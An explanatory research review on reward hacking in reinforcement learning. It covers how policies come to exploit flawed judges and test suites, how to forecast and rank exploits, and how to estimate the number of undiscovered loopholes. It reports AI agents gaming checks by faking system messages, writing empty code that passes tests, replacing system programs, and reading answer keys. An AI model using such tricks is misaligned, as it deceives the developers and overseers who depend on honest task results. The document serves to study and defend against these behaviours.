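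The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues used seven judging models and 14 classes of exploit. Every exploit was an empty answer, such as random characters, a bare claim to be correct or a fake system message. To measure false-positive rates, they gave each judge one standard phrase from each class on 471 problems.

The researchers planted the phrases because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model fell into any of the 14 classes. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 exploits per step. For each class, the researchers replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the policy's own correct answers in the fine-tuning data with examples of that class. They rotated the percentages across three seeds so that every class had each percentage once. This made propensity independent of the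 false-positive rate, so the experiment could separate their effects. Because the phrases were planted, the results are only weak evidence about exploits that a policy finds by itself.

After fine-tuning, the researchers measured propensity from 4,000 rollouts for each set of problems, about 5% of the number in a training run. They then carried out 36 main runs:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and three seeds.
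- Nine runs used three other judges on hard problems.
- Three control runs had no planted phrases.

An exploit reached onset in 12 of these runs. The table shows how often the highest-scoring class came first. It also covers two smaller sets of runs, described below.

| Score | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with two planted classes (6) | Runs with one class blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
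| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first class exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. The comparison in the last two columns is less balanced, because Lyu and colleagues chose those runs so that exposure and at least one of the simpler scores would give different predictions.

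The runs with two planted classes address a weakness of the main runs, where planted phrases made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the two-class runs they made up only 3% to 3.8%, closer to the small share of exploit data that was enough in *Countdown-Code*. In two of these runs, the policy wrote fake system messages more often than unsupported claims of a proof, but the judge accepted the claims three times as often, and the claims had the earlier onset both times. All six onsets fell within the predicted windows but came earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

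Exposure also helped predict whether a run would have any onset. In the first 24 runs, no class reached onset with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues applied this threshold to the nine runs with other judges, and its predictions were correct for eight of them. The threshold also helps explain why the policy exploited one of the original judges in only one of three runs on hard problems, since that was the only one of the three in which a class passed 1.92.

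The method can't rank exploits outside the 14 classes, which a larger policy might find.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All onsets in the main runs occurred on hard problems, where a rewarded exploit has a larger advantage because fewer other rollouts earn reward. During the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all rollouts on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

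Rejected exploits count too, and they have negative advantages. On average, an exploit gains from training only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's typical rollout. For an exploit with false-positive rate *f*, in groups where the judge accepts a share *q* of rollouts, the average advantage is approximately

(*f* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

A phrase with a false-positive rate of 61% does well on hard problems and slightly worse than average on easy ones:

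| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rollout accepted | 21% | 64% |
| Phrase accepted | 61% | 61% |
| Average advantage of the phrase | +0.98 | −0.06 |

If the policy writes the phrase equally often in both columns, its exposure is the same in both, so exposure alone overstates the risk on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues tested a second score that multiplies propensity by this average advantage. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, a class that reached onset had a higher exposure than one that didn't in 97.4% of comparisons. The figure was 99.3% for the second score and 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. So the false-positive rate alone is good at identifying classes that are unlikely to be exploited, and exposure is most useful for choosing among the rest.

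The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. The gap in advantages remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at only one collection, but they didn't train separate policies on hard and easy problems from that collection.

### Predictions after a patch

Lyu and colleagues did four patched runs, all on hard problems. They chose cases where exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different classes once the rule was in place, and they recorded their own predictions before training.

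| Class blocked by the rule | Predicted first exploit | Actual first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Class with the highest false-positive rate (two runs) | Same as before the patch | Same as before the patch |
| First exploit against the judge R1-Distill-Verifier | Class with the next-highest exposure | As predicted |
| First exploit against the judge Qwen2.5-Math | Fake system messages | Claims of authority |

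In the first two runs, the patch closed the loophole with the highest false-positive rate in an audit of the judge, but the policy rarely tried that loophole. A developer who ranked loopholes by false-positive rate would therefore have fixed the wrong one first.

The three correctly predicted exploits began at steps 60, 80 and 50. Lyu and colleagues had predicted steps 55, 61 and 66, with windows wide enough to include all three results.

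In the fourth run, fake system messages had the highest remaining exposure but did not spread. The judge accepted them on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting policy's ordinary answers, so they had almost no advantage. The policy instead exploited phrases such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", which ranked third by exposure. The score based on average advantage correctly ranked fake system messages lower, but it wrongly ranked unsupported claims of a proof first. Those claims were nearly tied with the phrases the policy exploited, at 2.15 and 2.04 expected rewards per step at the start.

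The exposure account can explain why the last two patches delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. The delay depends on the gap in starting exposure between the blocked class and the next one. If the blocked class starts at 4 rewarded exploits per step and the next at 3, the fitted curve gives onsets at steps 68 and 91, so the patch delays exploitation by 23 steps. If the next class starts at 0.5, the curve gives an onset well after step 500, but this estimate is unreliable because 0.5 is far below the exposures used to fit the curve.

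Short delays are unsurprising with so many planted substitutes. The same kind of patch could delay the next exploit much longer in an environment with one common exploit and only rare alternatives.

### Later takeovers

The first exploit to reach onset in a run can later be replaced by another. In one of the runs with two planted classes, the policy began by writing "{" in 2.5% of its rollouts and "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. "{" had about three times the exposure and reached onset first, at step 40. "Thought process:" reached onset at step 50 and had replaced "{" by the end of the run.

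This happens because each answer is compared with the average, which rises as "{" becomes more common. At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of the policy's answers, so both phrases did far better than average, and the more common one collected rewards faster. Once most answers are "{", the average acceptance rate approaches 69%, so writing "{" brings almost no advantage, but "Thought process:" still does better than average.

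Six of the runs had a second onset, and in all six the later class had the higher false-positive rate. For a later class to take over, the policy must also still be producing it. In another run, a class with a higher false-positive rate disappeared from the policy's answers before it could take over, so the first exploit kept its lead. Exposure at the start does not show which classes the policy will still be producing later in training.

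Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the general rule with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a behaviour that someone can identify from the output alone, it reads

change in average frequency = Cov(*w*, *s*)

where *s* is 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The behaviour becomes more common if the outputs that show it gain more probability than the others. The covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs, so its value can change at every step. A behaviour that no output shows has zero covariance and can't grow, although a language model gives almost every output some small probability.

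Soubki and colleagues found that the equation closely tracked how far a small model followed wrong hints during GRPO training. Calculating *w* requires the updated policy, so the equation can explain a takeover from saved checkpoints but can't forecast one before training.

Before a second or third round, researchers need to measure exposure again on the policy that will start the round. If they restart from the original model, the propensities they measured earlier are still valid, and they only need to check how the patch changed the false-positive rates. If they continue training the policy from the previous round, its propensities are different, and its higher average reward also changes the advantage of every exploit.

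Takeovers can also mislead researchers about what to patch. If they looked only at the end of the run above, they would block "Thought process:" and leave "{" open. A restarted policy would probably exploit "{" again, since "{" had the higher exposure from the beginning. Researchers would find both exploits if they read rollouts from the first onset as well as the last step.

An audit of the verifier can also go out of date. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They suggest that audits on fixed sets of answers may understate how many exploitable errors a policy can produce, but say nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

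### Exploits mixed with real work

The empty answers that Lyu and colleagues studied never contained a solution. Other exploits can appear alongside real work, and the policy may then produce them more often simply because it is getting better at the task.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to do sums with decimal numbers. Their verifier was accurate except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. The policy learned to put "Certainly" at the start of mostly correct solutions, but when the word was "python", it wrote code with made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

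Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Phrases that were rare at first spread if they usually appeared in correct answers and faded if they usually appeared in wrong ones. Two equally rare phrases could therefore develop in opposite ways, even though the verifier accepted every answer with the chosen phrase. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a policy tends to discover a rewarded feature later if good answers seldom contain it.

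The number of problems on which the same exploit works also matters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a very small model and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The accepted wrong answer was the same for every problem in some runs and different for each problem in others, but the verifier made equally many errors in both cases.

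Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the verifier would accept. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% after training. When all problems had the same accepted wrong answer, it rose to 16%, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The results differed because the problems share the model's parameters. Training on a problem where the verifier accepts a given wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems, and training on a problem where the verifier rejects it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the difference between the two cases disappeared.

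The result with one shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds, and whether the share rose above its starting level also depended on the learning rate. The difference between shared and separate wrong answers was more consistent and held at every learning rate where training converged.

Li and colleagues compared repairs that removed equal numbers of verifier errors and found that true accuracy could differ by as much as 38 percentage points. They recommend first repairing mistakes that the model already makes on many problems. This is close to ranking loopholes by exposure, because a wrong answer that the model often gives and the verifier accepts on many problems has both a high propensity and a high false-positive rate.

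### Simulating a run before training

*SimHack* describes a way to forecast when half of a policy's rollouts will contain exploits. The researchers found that the starting rate of exploitation was not enough to predict this. Some policies with a higher starting rate took longer to reach that point, and the same policy could reach it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts. This is compatible with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who ranked exploits within a single run, where the training settings were the same for all of them.

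For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the chances that a rollout will be correct, an exploit or something else. It works in four steps.

1. Sample the starting policy on every problem to estimate these chances.
2. Use records from a few real training runs to learn how rewarded rollouts on one problem change the chances on all the others.
3. Simulate a new run by drawing random outcomes, comparing their rewards as GRPO would, and updating the chances after each step.
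4. Repeat the simulation 100 times to get a range of onset times.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict onsets for a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family under eight training set-ups, and checked the predictions against ten real runs of each set-up.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
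|---|---|---|
| *SimHack* | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator did better than running each set-up five times, partly because the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. Both methods had exactly zero error on one set-up, which used a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never reached onset, since the researchers recorded such runs as reaching it at the last step. Without that set-up, the average error would be 12.9% for *SimHack* and 26.9% for the five runs, so *SimHack* would still have about half the error.

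The forecasts also carried over to runs with different numbers of rollouts per problem from the 16 used in the ten fitting runs. For the larger model, the error was 19.3% with 32 rollouts and 8.5% with 64. Onset generally came earlier with more rollouts, as one would expect if a rare exploit has more chances to appear and earn reward.

Developers can use such forecasts to delay exploitation without finding every loophole. The researchers simulated training on the same problems in different orders, then tested four promising orders in real training. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier exploitation than many of the alternatives, probably because it groups the hard problems near the end, where there are few correct solutions to compete with exploits.

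The compute saved depends on how many set-ups a developer wants to compare. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. The researchers also sampled the starting policy 1,024 times on each of 992 problems. That is about a million rollouts, about 20 times as many as in an average run of the larger model. However, sampling takes less compute than training, and they could reuse the results for every set-up with the same starting policy.

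Forecasting the next exploit after a patch would be harder. *SimHack* puts all exploits into one category, so its simulator can't predict which exploit will replace a patched one. The researchers fitted the simulator separately to two loopholes, one that let the policy rewrite its tests and one that rewarded answers copied from the examples. They did not test whether records from one loophole can predict onset for another. After a patch, a developer might therefore need new training runs that already contain the next exploit in order to forecast it.

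If an exploit fits no known class and did not appear in the earlier runs, researchers may have to look for warnings during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score based on probes of the policy's checkpoints. On average, the score crossed its warning level near step 124, about 40 steps before exploits reached a sustained 25% of rollouts. That would leave time to stop a run and look for the loophole, though the lead could be shorter in an environment where the warning level is untested.

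## How many different exploits does an environment hold?

Researchers who train a policy many times on an unpatched environment and list the exploits it uses can miss most of the exploits available. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward, so separate runs tend to settle on the same one or two exploits. Other exploits may appear only when these stop earning reward.

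The experiments of Lyu and colleagues show that a single run can reveal only a few of the exploits available. Their policies started with 14 planted classes of empty answer, but the 12 main runs with exploitation had only 14 onsets in total. Some of the other classes had a realistic chance of reaching onset. In ten cases on hard problems, a class never reached onset even though its exposure was at least as high as that of a class that did in another run. In nine of the ten, a class with higher exposure did reach onset in the same run.

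### Ten strategies instead of two

Fuchs and colleagues measured this undercount in their ice-hockey study. The policy controls a forward who skates alone towards the computer-controlled goalkeeper. The policy uses the same buttons and sticks as a human player and acts only once every five frames, so it can't rely on superhuman reactions. It earns reward for goals, plus some extra for moving the puck closer to the goal and taking shots likely to go in.

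The 20 unpatched runs described earlier produced only two strategies. Nine agents chose the snapshot from the left and 11 chose the backhand shot from the right. When the researchers stopped rewarding strategies that had already been found, ten agents trained one after another produced ten strategies, the original two and eight that none of the unpatched runs had settled on.

Fuchs and colleagues call their method Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID). It works as follows:

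1. Start with a list of known strategies. The list can be empty, or testers can fill it with exploits that nobody has fixed yet and with shots that the designers want to allow.
2. Train a new agent from scratch, giving no reward for a goal that matches a strategy on the list.
3. Stop when the agent scores on 90% of its attempts or has not improved for 50,000 training steps.
4. Let the best version of the agent play until it has scored 100 goals, and record its average shot position and most common type of shot.
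5. Add this strategy to the list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts.
6. Return to step 2.

The count of ten depends on the rule for matching strategies, which requires the same type of shot from within two metres of the recorded position. In one run, the second and eighth strategies used almost the same position and counted as different only because they used different types of shot. Fuchs and colleagues expect a rule based on position alone to give a lower count.

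The number of exploits found also depends on how well the learning algorithm explores. Fuchs and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic, which encourages the agent to vary its actions as well as seek high reward. An algorithm that settles on one behaviour too early may find nothing else once that behaviour stops earning reward, which would make the environment seem to hold few exploits.

In RAID's first run, six of its strategies resembled exploits that human testers had found in manual sessions lasting hours. Those exploits were still open because the researchers were using an outdated version of the game. The match is good evidence that RAID finds real weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many of the testers' exploits RAID missed. Someone who knows the game also has to review each strategy, because a shot that often scores may simply be good hockey rather than an exploit.

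### When has the search run out?

Fuchs and colleagues let one run continue for 30 iterations, which took 48 hours on a single computer. New strategies became steadily rarer:

| Iterations | Strategies added to the list |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 6 |
| 21–30 | 3 |

If the number of new strategies kept halving every ten iterations, about three more would follow the 19 already found. This is a rough guess because it extends a trend based on only three numbers.

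An iteration can fail even when strategies remain to be found. Iterations 27, 28 and 29 failed, but iteration 30 succeeded with the same list of excluded strategies. Stopping the search after two failures in a row would have ended this run at iteration 21, with 16 strategies instead of 19. Training several seeds in each iteration would make such a rule less likely to end the search too early.

The result of a search also depends on its seed. A second run of ten iterations found mostly the same strategies as the first, but in a different order. Software engineers sometimes use this kind of overlap to estimate how many defects a program contains, with a method ecologists developed for counting animals. If two independent searches find ten strategies each and *m* of them appear in both, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / *m*.

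Fuchs and colleagues don't give an exact overlap, but "most" of ten would be between six and nine, which gives an estimate of 11 to 17 strategies. The longer run found 19. The estimate is probably too low because both searches tend to find the easiest strategies first, so they overlap more than they would if every strategy were equally easy to find.

One agent partly escaped the exclusion rule by shooting from two places, and an agent could escape it completely. If an agent took half its shots from each of two places more than four metres apart, its average position would be more than two metres from both, so the next agent could earn full reward for shooting from the same two places. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping each agent's shots into clusters so that RAID could exclude each place separately.

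### Measuring diversity

The number of exploit classes is the simplest measure of diversity, but it gives a class that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared a hundred times. *Evenness* describes how equally the observations are spread over the classes. A common way to calculate it, for *S* classes with shares *p*, is

evenness = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *S*

Evenness equals 1 if all classes are equally common and approaches 0 if one class accounts for almost all cases. The 20 unpatched hockey runs have an evenness of 0.99, because nine used one strategy and 11 used the other. If 19 had used one strategy and one had used the other, evenness would be 0.29. High evenness doesn't mean that an environment holds many exploits, so researchers should report it alongside the number of classes.

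In a patch-and-retrain experiment, the number of new exploit classes per round is more informative than the total. For example, if two environments each yield 12 classes over six rounds, but one yields ten in the first round and the other yields two in every round, only the first seems close to exhausted.

None of these measures estimates how many classes nobody has seen yet. Two estimators that do so rely on the rarest classes in a sample. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed one of them while working on German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If *f*₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once among *n* observations, the Good–Turing estimate is

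chance that the next observation is a new class ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

If many classes in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed others. A new class is unlikely if every class has already appeared several times.

The other estimator, Chao1, estimates the total number of classes. It also uses *f*₂, the number of classes that appear exactly twice:

total ≈ *S* + ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

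### Estimating what software tests have missed

These estimators already have a use in software testing. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a survey of species, where each input is an animal and each path through the program is a species. Engineers can then estimate how much remains to be discovered and decide whether to keep fuzzing.

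In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would follow a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. Chao1 gave a total of about 6,370 paths, so the fuzzer appeared to have found 78% of them. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was about 18% higher than the final one.

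The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path. At 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, although the estimated chance that an input would reveal a new path had fallen by about 90%. Researchers who watch for new exploits could likewise read too much into one recent success or a short run of failures.

Böhme notes that such estimates cover only what that particular fuzzer could find. Likewise, an estimate of how many exploits an environment holds covers only those that a particular policy and training method can find, and another policy may find more.

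### Why Good–Turing misses the other eight strategies

In the 20 unpatched hockey runs, no strategy appeared exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates a zero chance (0 / 20) that the next run will settle on a new strategy. No strategy appeared exactly twice either, so the Chao1 formula divides by zero, but a common variant that avoids this estimates a total of two strategies. Withdrawing reward nevertheless revealed eight more.

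Small samples are part of the problem. If each run had a 10% chance of settling on a third strategy, there would be about a 12% chance that none of 20 runs did. But more unpatched runs might not have helped much, because the two favoured strategies earned the most reward and the algorithm could have kept learning them in hundreds of further runs.

The estimate may be close to correct if the question is whether another *unpatched* run would settle on something new. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, states that Good–Turing applies only to what remains unseen under the current generator, the process that produced the sample. A patch changes that process. Agents that would have taken the snapshot from the left have to do something else, and the earlier sample contains no information about what they will do.

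Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, discuss a similar problem in software, where a bug can act like a closed door. Users can't reach the bugs behind it until someone fixes it, so those bugs don't appear in test reports. The paper argues that Good–Turing still gives a cautious estimate of the share of users who would meet an undiscovered bug, because the bugs behind a door can't affect more users than reach the door.

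They make this claim only about the software in its current state, and that restriction is crucial for patching. If 45% of users stop at a known bug, up to 45% could meet a hidden one once engineers fix the known one, even if the Good–Turing estimate was zero before the fix. In the hockey game, all 20 agents stopped at one of two such bugs, so the argument places no useful limit on how often agents would meet hidden bugs after both were fixed.

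Researchers can still use the estimators if they take a new sample after each patch. Suppose they closed both hockey strategies, trained 20 new agents with different seeds on the same patched game, and found six strategies that appeared 11, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. These figures are invented, but the comparison shows what the measures add:

| Measure | 20 unpatched runs | 20 invented runs after a patch |
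|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | 2 | 6 |
| Evenness | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Chance that another run finds a new strategy (Good–Turing) | 0% | 15% |
| Estimated total (Chao1) | 2 | 10.3 |

After the patch, another run would have about a 15% chance of finding a seventh strategy, so it would be worth training more agents before deciding what to patch next. RAID can't estimate this chance because it trains only one agent before changing the reward again.

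### Choosing what to count

Both estimators work best when observations are independent, so researchers should count runs rather than rollouts. Rollouts in the same run are closely related, and an exploit that appeared once early in training may appear thousands of times by the end. Counting rollouts would then make *f*₁ very small and suggest that almost no exploits remained to be found.

A single run can also reveal several exploits at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) studies the equivalent problem in software, where one input may reach a whole section of code for the first time. In its example, the 100th input raises the number of code elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. This raises the Good–Turing estimate to 10.21, which can't be a probability.

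They instead count the inputs that contain at least one such element. In the illustration, three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. In tests on real programs, the median error of their improved method was one-fifth that of Good–Turing. The same correction would work for exploits. If one run in 20 used five exploits that no other run used, Good–Turing would give 5 / 20, or 25%, while counting runs with at least one such exploit would give 1 / 20, or 5%.

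Learning also makes estimation harder. Many fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. Reinforcement learning changes the policy after every step, so an estimate from early in a run may not apply later. Using separate runs with the same patch and budget avoids most of this problem, but those runs can't be used to predict what longer ones would find.

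Estimates of a total are also hard to check. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 estimators that researchers have applied to software and points out that nobody knows the true total for most large programs. It proposes generating artificial programs whose reachable parts are known. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier evaluations, such estimators tended to give totals that were too low.

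Researchers could test the estimators on exploits by planting a known number of loopholes. They would have to build the whole environment themselves, because a list of known loopholes, such as SocioHack's answer key, may be incomplete.

### A survey of exploitable tasks

RAID searched one game in depth, while *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for exploits across 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. In each task, an AI agent uses a computer's command line to do a job, such as configuring a service or training a model, and a set of tests checks the result.

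Bercovich and colleagues searched for exploits by prompting models, without training a policy. They added an instruction to each prompt telling the agent to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. The agents could not read the tests. In more than 40,000 attempts with several models and versions of the instruction, 395 tasks appeared to have at least one exploit. The researchers then ran further attempts on these tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A judging model separated exploits from legitimate solutions, and people checked some of its decisions. This left 331 exploitable tasks, or about 18% of the full set.

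Zhong and colleagues describe the same survey in their later paper on repairing benchmarks, but give slightly different numbers:

| | Bercovich and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 1,860 | 1,968 |
| Exploitable tasks | 331 | 323 |
| Exploitable tasks from SETA, the largest benchmark | 241 | 238 |
| Exploitable tasks from the other four benchmarks | 90 | 85 |
| Reported or implied share | 17.8% | 16.4% |

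The larger task total includes 108 duplicates, because some benchmarks share tasks. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the exploitable tasks but not from the tasks tested, so their share is slightly too low. Removing them from both gives 17.4%. The papers still differ by eight exploitable tasks. Both report 3,632 successful exploit attempts, so this difference probably comes from how the researchers classified or counted tasks, not from new tests.

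The judging model seems to have made few serious mistakes about which tasks were exploitable. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 tasks with at least one exploit and found no false alarms. It is harder to show that a task has no exploit, because these models may have missed one and more capable models are now available.

### Several exploits in one task

Many of the tasks had more than one exploit. In one SETA task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supported three screen resolutions, so that a server could take screenshots of web pages. Agents found three ways to pass the tests without doing this:

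- They built empty software packages with the names of the required ones.
- They started a dummy process that looked like the display server and wrote files to make the start-up script appear to have worked.
- They replaced the program that lists screen resolutions with a script that printed the three expected values.

Zhong and colleagues call these exploits independent because a patch for one would leave the others open. For instance, a check that the listing program is genuine would not detect the empty packages. But a broader repair, such as taking a real screenshot at each resolution, would probably stop all three. Under the replay test described earlier, they could then count as three ways to exploit the same flaw, which is that the tests never used the display.

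The 3,632 successful attempts amount to about 11 per exploitable task. This doesn't mean that each task has 11 exploits, since several attempts may have used the same trick. Bercovich and colleagues sorted the attempts into 11 categories, of which these were the commonest:

| Category | Attempts | Share of all successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the tests but does no real work | 2,243 | 62% |
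| Made-up output | 1,071 | 29% |
| Following the wording of the task but not its purpose | 849 | 23% |
| Reading the tests or answer keys | 529 | 15% |
| Replacing or altering system programs | 428 | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an attempt can belong to several categories, and the average attempt belongs to 1.8. The 11 categories describe what the agent did, not which flaw it used, so they can't serve as a count of the patches needed. For example, one piece of empty code may pass because the test only checks whether a file exists, and another because the test checks a single known value. Bercovich and colleagues also say the exploits are specific to each task, which makes them harder to patch than a flaw in software that all the tasks share.

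The counts also depend on which model searches and whether it can read the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, even though the prompt told it to look for a shortcut, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it honestly in 38 of 2,163. When Zhong and colleagues repeatedly attacked and repaired a set of programming tasks, attackers that couldn't read the tests stopped finding new exploits within two to five rounds, but attackers that could were still finding them after 14.

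## What do held-out exploit classes test?

Researchers use the term "held-out exploits" for two different experiments. In the first, they train a model on some exploits and test whether it uses others. In the second, they repair a verifier against some exploits and test whether others still work. If half of the unseen exploits succeed, this means in the first experiment that exploitation has spread well beyond the training examples, and in the second that the repairs missed half of the attacks.

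| | Held out from training | Held out from patching |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers change | The model | The verifier |
| What they test | Whether the model uses exploits it never saw | Whether attacks the repairer never saw still work |
| What a high success rate suggests | The model learned more than one trick | The patches were too narrow |

Both matter for patch-and-retrain experiments, because a further exploit needs a flaw that the patches left open and a policy that tries it.

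### Training on some exploits and testing on others

*Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed that the research group EleutherAI built to study how exploitation emerges and spreads. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier provides the ground truth. The problem descriptions contain hints about the flaw, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages.

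The team first tried reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the prompts, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from programs with unintentional bugs that the flawed verifier missed.

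EleutherAI therefore switched to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers trained models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested the models on the other 13.

| Model | Unseen exploits used when asked to look | When not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to exploit the unseen types, but GPT-OSS did so far more often without being asked. This difference would matter a lot in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behavior the policy tries. If the unprompted rates applied to every problem, about 90% of groups of eight GPT-OSS rollouts would contain an exploit, compared with at most 34% for Qwen. EleutherAI suspects this is why Qwen learned to exploit so slowly, but did not run the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS to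 check.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, with some exceptions, including one type that both models could exploit only after fine-tuning. The hints also make the test easier than finding exploits without them, since a model can succeed by noticing a described flaw and acting on it.

EleutherAI later fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on a larger version of djinn with about 1,200 problems. The team again avoided reinforcement learning, partly because fine-tuning allowed many more experiments and partly because of software problems. This time it trained the model on 14 exploit types and held out ten for testing. The model used the held-out types in 0.03% of attempts at the first checkpoint and 61% at the last.

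This rise may not show that exploitation spread to unseen types, because the model may have trained on the test types. EleutherAI describes the training data in one place as the 674 problems of the training types and in another as the 611 problems of the test types. EleutherAI also equates 282 steps of four problems each with about 1.9 passes through the data, which implies about 594 problems and so fits the test set better.

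Even with the intended split, some test types closely resemble training types. In one training type, the verifier skips all tests if the program contains a certain token, and one test type works the same way with a different token. Four training types and four test types expose the expected answers, though in different ways. A stricter split would put all exploits that rely on exposed answers on the same side.

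Some early successes may also have been accidental. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, this fell to 16.7%. Researchers who count only successes could mistake bad code that happened to trigger an exploit for learned behavior.

EleutherAI also tried to predict which types the model would later exploit. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text from a copy trained on exploits, then used the results to estimate how often the model would exploit a problem unaided. The early estimates were far too low, but their trend separated the six cases that later passed a 10% exploit rate from the ten that did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that had not trained on exploits, which made the task much easier than forecasting a single run.

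### A few bad examples before reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* shows that a small number of exploits in the fine-tuning data can change what a model learns in later reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained eight models on the arithmetic game with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit it.

The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage with 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these (roughly 190) had passed by using an exploit. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never used exploits, but this changed quickly during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not exploited the game before, did so in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak.

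Not every model was susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. One of these, Llama 3.2 3B, reached about 80% when the researchers used a set of 2,000 examples, at least 5% of them exploits. In the three small models they tested this way, exploitation began earlier when the share of exploits was higher.

When the researchers removed the exploits from the original fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly exploited the game. It also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried.

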